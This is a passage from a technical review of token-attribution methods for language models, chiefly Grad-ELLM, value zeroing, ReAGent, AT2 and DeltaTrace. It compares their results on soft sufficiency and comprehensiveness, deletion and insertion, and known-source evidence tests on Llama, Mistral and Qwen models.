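The bias is large in practice. On IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1 8B, the raw scores of value zeroing kept 8 words on average, attention 17, five gradient-based methods 18 to 21, Grad-ELLM 62 and random scores 80. Soft-NS rose in almost the same order, from 0.032 for value zeroing to 0.052 for attention, about 0.09 for the gradient-based methods, 0.132 for random scores and 0.138 for Grad-ELLM. Without a correction, random scores would look better than every method except Grad-ELLM.

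### Results for Grad-ELLM

Huang and Chan ran the corrected tests on Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with five datasets. IMDb and SST-2 contain film reviews to classify, and BoolQ contains true-or-false questions about a passage. The other two require longer outputs. The model answers questions about characters in short stories for TellMeWhy and continues a biography for WikiBio. They did not test GAE, so Grad-ELLM is the only method in the comparison that weights attention by gradients.

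Value zeroing, one of the other methods, sets a token's value vectors to zero and measures how the output changes. This removes the token's contribution through attention without changing the attention weights. Attention times gradient estimates the effect of the same removal to first order. Value zeroing measures that effect directly, but it requires a separate run for every token.

In the revised paper, Grad-ELLM has the best average π-Soft-NC on both models, 0.919 on Llama and 0.520 on Mistral, and no method dominates on π-Soft-NS. The Llama result depends on BoolQ. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM's average is about 0.55, slightly below raw attention and value zeroing at about 0.57.

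For Grad-ELLM to average 0.919, its BoolQ result must be about 2.4. A Soft-NC above 1 means that removing some of the words changed the output more than blanking the whole text. This is possible when the model's answer to a blank text happens to resemble its answer to the full text. For example, if Δ₀ is 0.2 and the partly masked text gives a distance of 0.5, the ratio is 2.5. A few texts with a small Δ₀ can therefore dominate an average, and a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the method found the right words.

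Attribution methods beat random scores only when the masking keeps more than half of the words. In the first version of the paper, random scores had a higher average π-Soft-NC than Grad-ELLM on Mistral (0.548 against 0.491) and came close to it on Llama (1.078 against 1.115). Huang and Chan suggested that Mistral's attention design makes it rely more evenly on the whole text, but this wouldn't explain why random scores also came second on Llama. A simpler explanation is that a text with half its words blanked is so unusual that it matters little which words are blanked.

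When some embeddings become zero, the model redistributes its attention over the rest. This causes part of the damage, changing the output for reasons that have little to do with the content of the missing words. The fixed-routing test removes this effect by reusing the attention maps from the original text for every masked version, so masking changes only the information that the tokens supply.

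The table gives average fixed-routing results for all five datasets and ordinary deletion and insertion results for the three classification datasets. The ordinary tests remove or restore 5% of the tokens at a time and record how often the decision differs from the original. Each cell lists Llama first, then Mistral. Lower is better only for insertion.

| Method | Fixed-routing π-Soft-NS | Fixed-routing π-Soft-NC | Deletion | Insertion |
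|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.482 / 0.476 | 0.466 / 0.602 | 0.231 / 0.238 | 0.213 / 0.224 |
| ReAGent | 0.506 / 0.487 | 0.443 / 0.622 | 0.237 / 0.233 | 0.212 / 0.218 |
| Attention | 0.569 / 0.542 | 0.516 / 0.609 | 0.276 / 0.302 | 0.152 / 0.143 |
| Gradient × input | 0.582 / 0.551 | 0.523 / 0.611 | 0.265 / 0.260 | 0.144 / 0.143 |
| Value zeroing | 0.574 / 0.533 | 0.532 / 0.609 | 0.286 / 0.283 | 0.150 / 0.162 |
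| Grad-ELLM | 0.566 / 0.527 | 0.500 / 0.664 | 0.269 / 0.271 | 0.175 / 0.174 |

With fixed attention maps, every method beats random scores on sufficiency. But Grad-ELLM does worse than gradient times input in three of the four fixed-attention comparisons, even though fixing the attention weights should favor a method that estimates messages. This may be because its min–max weights no longer match the model's actual attention weights.

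Grad-ELLM's one lead, on Mistral's comprehensiveness, again comes from a single dataset, SST-2. It scored 1.076 there, but random scores got 1.031 and ReAGent got 1.262, so the result is weak evidence of heatmap quality. Over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averages 0.56 and raw attention 0.58.

Grad-ELLM does poorly on the insertion test, beating only ReAGent and random scores. Huang and Chan explain that its heatmaps give many tokens similar scores, so a little noise can change their order. They consider the soft measures a better test because these depend on the whole distribution of scores. But the order matters to a user who reads only the highlighted words, so the insertion and deletion tests are more relevant for that use.

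They also argue that value zeroing should set the upper limit in deletion tests that measure probability, because it measures the effect of removal directly. This holds only when each token affects the output independently. When two words express the same judgement, value zeroing can underrate both, as leave-one-out scores can.

ReAGent does about as well as random scores on most of these measures, although it had a large lead in Zhao and Shan's experiments. Those experiments used older models and the uncorrected measures, and either could account for the difference. ReAGent also took 17.5 seconds to produce a heatmap for a film review on Llama, more than 50 times as long as Grad-ELLM.

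Raw attention did surprisingly well in the comparison, including on a larger model. On Llama-3.1 70B, attention from the last layer had the highest average π-Soft-NS, at 0.619 against 0.593 for Grad-ELLM. Grad-ELLM led on π-Soft-NC, at 0.420 against 0.416 for attention, but without BoolQ it scored 0.392 and attention scored 0.402. These results don't show that weighting attention by gradients, at least as Grad-ELLM does it, improves on raw attention for text generation.

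### Tests with a known source

One way to test an attribution method is to build a text in which only one part can supply the answer, then check whether that part gets high scores. This test doesn't need masked inputs, but it assumes that the model used the intended part. That assumption is safest when the text contains no other clue and the model couldn't have known the answer from training.

Zhao and Shan ran a test of this kind on LongRA with a small version of GPT-2. Each text mentions a word such as "Japan" early on, continues with an irrelevant sentence and leads up to the related word "Tokyo". They checked whether each method's highest-scoring tokens included the earlier related word and avoided the irrelevant sentence.

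| Method | Includes the related word | Avoids the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 98.7% | 50.3% |
| Attention rollout | 35.7% | 93.0% |
| Attention, averaged | 93.6% | 70.7% |
| ReAGent | 93.0% | 71.0% |

Averaged attention and ReAGent are practically tied on this test. But on the soft measures, with the same model and dataset, ReAGent had a Soft-NC of 4.01 and attention scored −0.23, slightly worse than random. At least one of the two tests must be a poor measure of which words the model used. Rollout usually missed the related word and also avoided the distraction, as one would expect if its scores had shifted to the first few tokens.

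The mixed texts that Pramanik and colleagues built, with a story placed before a science passage, also have a known source. Like HETA's impossibly high score on these texts, ContextCite's score of −0.09 on Llama is hard to accept. ContextCite fits a linear model to the effects of many ablations, and it supposedly gave slightly more credit to the story than to the evidence. The scoring may be responsible, because it counts all the credit assigned to the story but only the credit assigned to marked words in the science passage, while ContextCite scores whole sentences. If four of a sentence's 20 words are marked and its credit is spread evenly, only a fifth of that credit counts.

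HETA also did badly in a comparison by other researchers. Yuan and colleagues tested eight methods on a model that takes images and text as input. On MMStar, a set of visual questions, HETA had the worst results when they deleted or restored image patches. When they ranked patches and words together, HETA did better than ReAGent and about as well as attention rollout, beating rollout on one of the two tests and losing to it on the other.

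The most extensive known-source test is in *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026). In some texts, Qwen3-8B had to retrieve values from key-value sentences planted among distractors, and in others it had to follow a chain of variable assignments. The test also included 48 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several sentences.

Their own method, DeltaTrace, compares two runs of the model, one on the original text and one with the source tokens replaced by an end-of-sequence token. It then works backward like a gradient computation but uses the slope between the two runs instead of the slope at a single point. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is saturated at x = 2, so its gradient there is zero, but its slope between x = 0 and x = 2 is 0.5. Multiplying that slope by the distance of 2 gives the full change of 1. In attention, DeltaTrace averages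 the weights and the value vectors over the two runs. It keeps the signs of its scores, which add up to the change in the answer's log-probability.

The table gives the percentage of planted evidence among each method's highest-scoring tokens. These are the top 10% of tokens for the retrieval tasks and the top 10% to 30% for the chains. The HotpotQA row gives the percentage of questions for which all supporting sentences fit within 30% of the text. The FlashTrace method follows credit back through the model's written reasoning.

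| Task | ReAGent | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values of two keys | 24.4 | 21.5 | 46.3 | 67.2 |
| Values of eight keys | 0.5 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 13.6 |
| Two values of one key | 18.0 | 25.4 | 53.5 | 77.8 |
| Variable chains, average | 29.8 | 79.0 | 76.6 | 87.8 |
| HotpotQA | 35.4 | 87.5 | 75.0 | 85.4 |

With eight keys, a random tenth of the tokens would contain about 10% of the evidence, so every method except DeltaTrace did worse than chance. ReAGent is especially unsuited to such texts. If a planted sentence has ten tokens and each step replaces 30% of the text, the sentence has only about a 3% chance of surviving intact. Almost every step damages the evidence, so the fall in probability hardly depends on which tokens the method picked.

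AttnLRP did well on the variable chains and found all the evidence for 42 of the 48 HotpotQA questions, one more than DeltaTrace. Yet on HotpotQA it had the worst deletion result of the seven methods that Liang and colleagues compared, 0.155 against 0.028 for DeltaTrace (lower is better). The evidence test adds up the positive scores in each sentence, which evens out errors, whereas the deletion test ranks individual tokens and removes them in 20 batches, highest scores first.

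The deletion test favors DeltaTrace because it replaces tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses for its comparison run. The search for planted evidence is fairer in this respect, and DeltaTrace led in all ten retrieval and chain tasks.

### Comparisons with ablation

One can also remove parts of the context and check whether the attribution scores predict the effect on the answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses such ablations as training data. Its method, AT2, gives every attention head a coefficient and adjusts the coefficients until the weighted sum of the attention maps predicts the effect of removing random sets of tokens. After training, AT2 can score a new answer without ablations. With a fraction of the computation, it produced scores comparable to those of methods that run ablations for every text, even where a plain average over heads and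 layers was quite inaccurate. Using the scores to remove unimportant context also improved the models' answers on HotpotQA.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) suggests that attention can predict ablation effects because an attention weight scales both the information one position receives from another and the gradient that flows back between them. The exact gradient has further terms, because changing a token also changes its key and therefore the attention weights. Attention times gradient omits the same terms within its own layer.

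AT2 and gradient-weighted attention both weight heads differently instead of averaging them equally. AT2 learns one coefficient per head from the effects of actually removing text. It applies the same coefficients to every text, so, like Grad-CAM, it cannot give different weights to connections within a head. Gradients give each connection its own weight and need no training, but they are local estimates and may miss the effect of removing a whole passage.

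Comparing the two on the same passages would show which limitation matters more. Zhao and Shan, Pramanik and colleagues, and Liang and colleagues did not include GAE in their known-source tests. The closest evidence comes from a question-answering test by Achtibat and colleagues, in which the token GAE scored highest was usually in the marked answer. But finding the answer in a short text is easier than finding planted sentences among distractors, and the test did not check what happened when the answer was removed.
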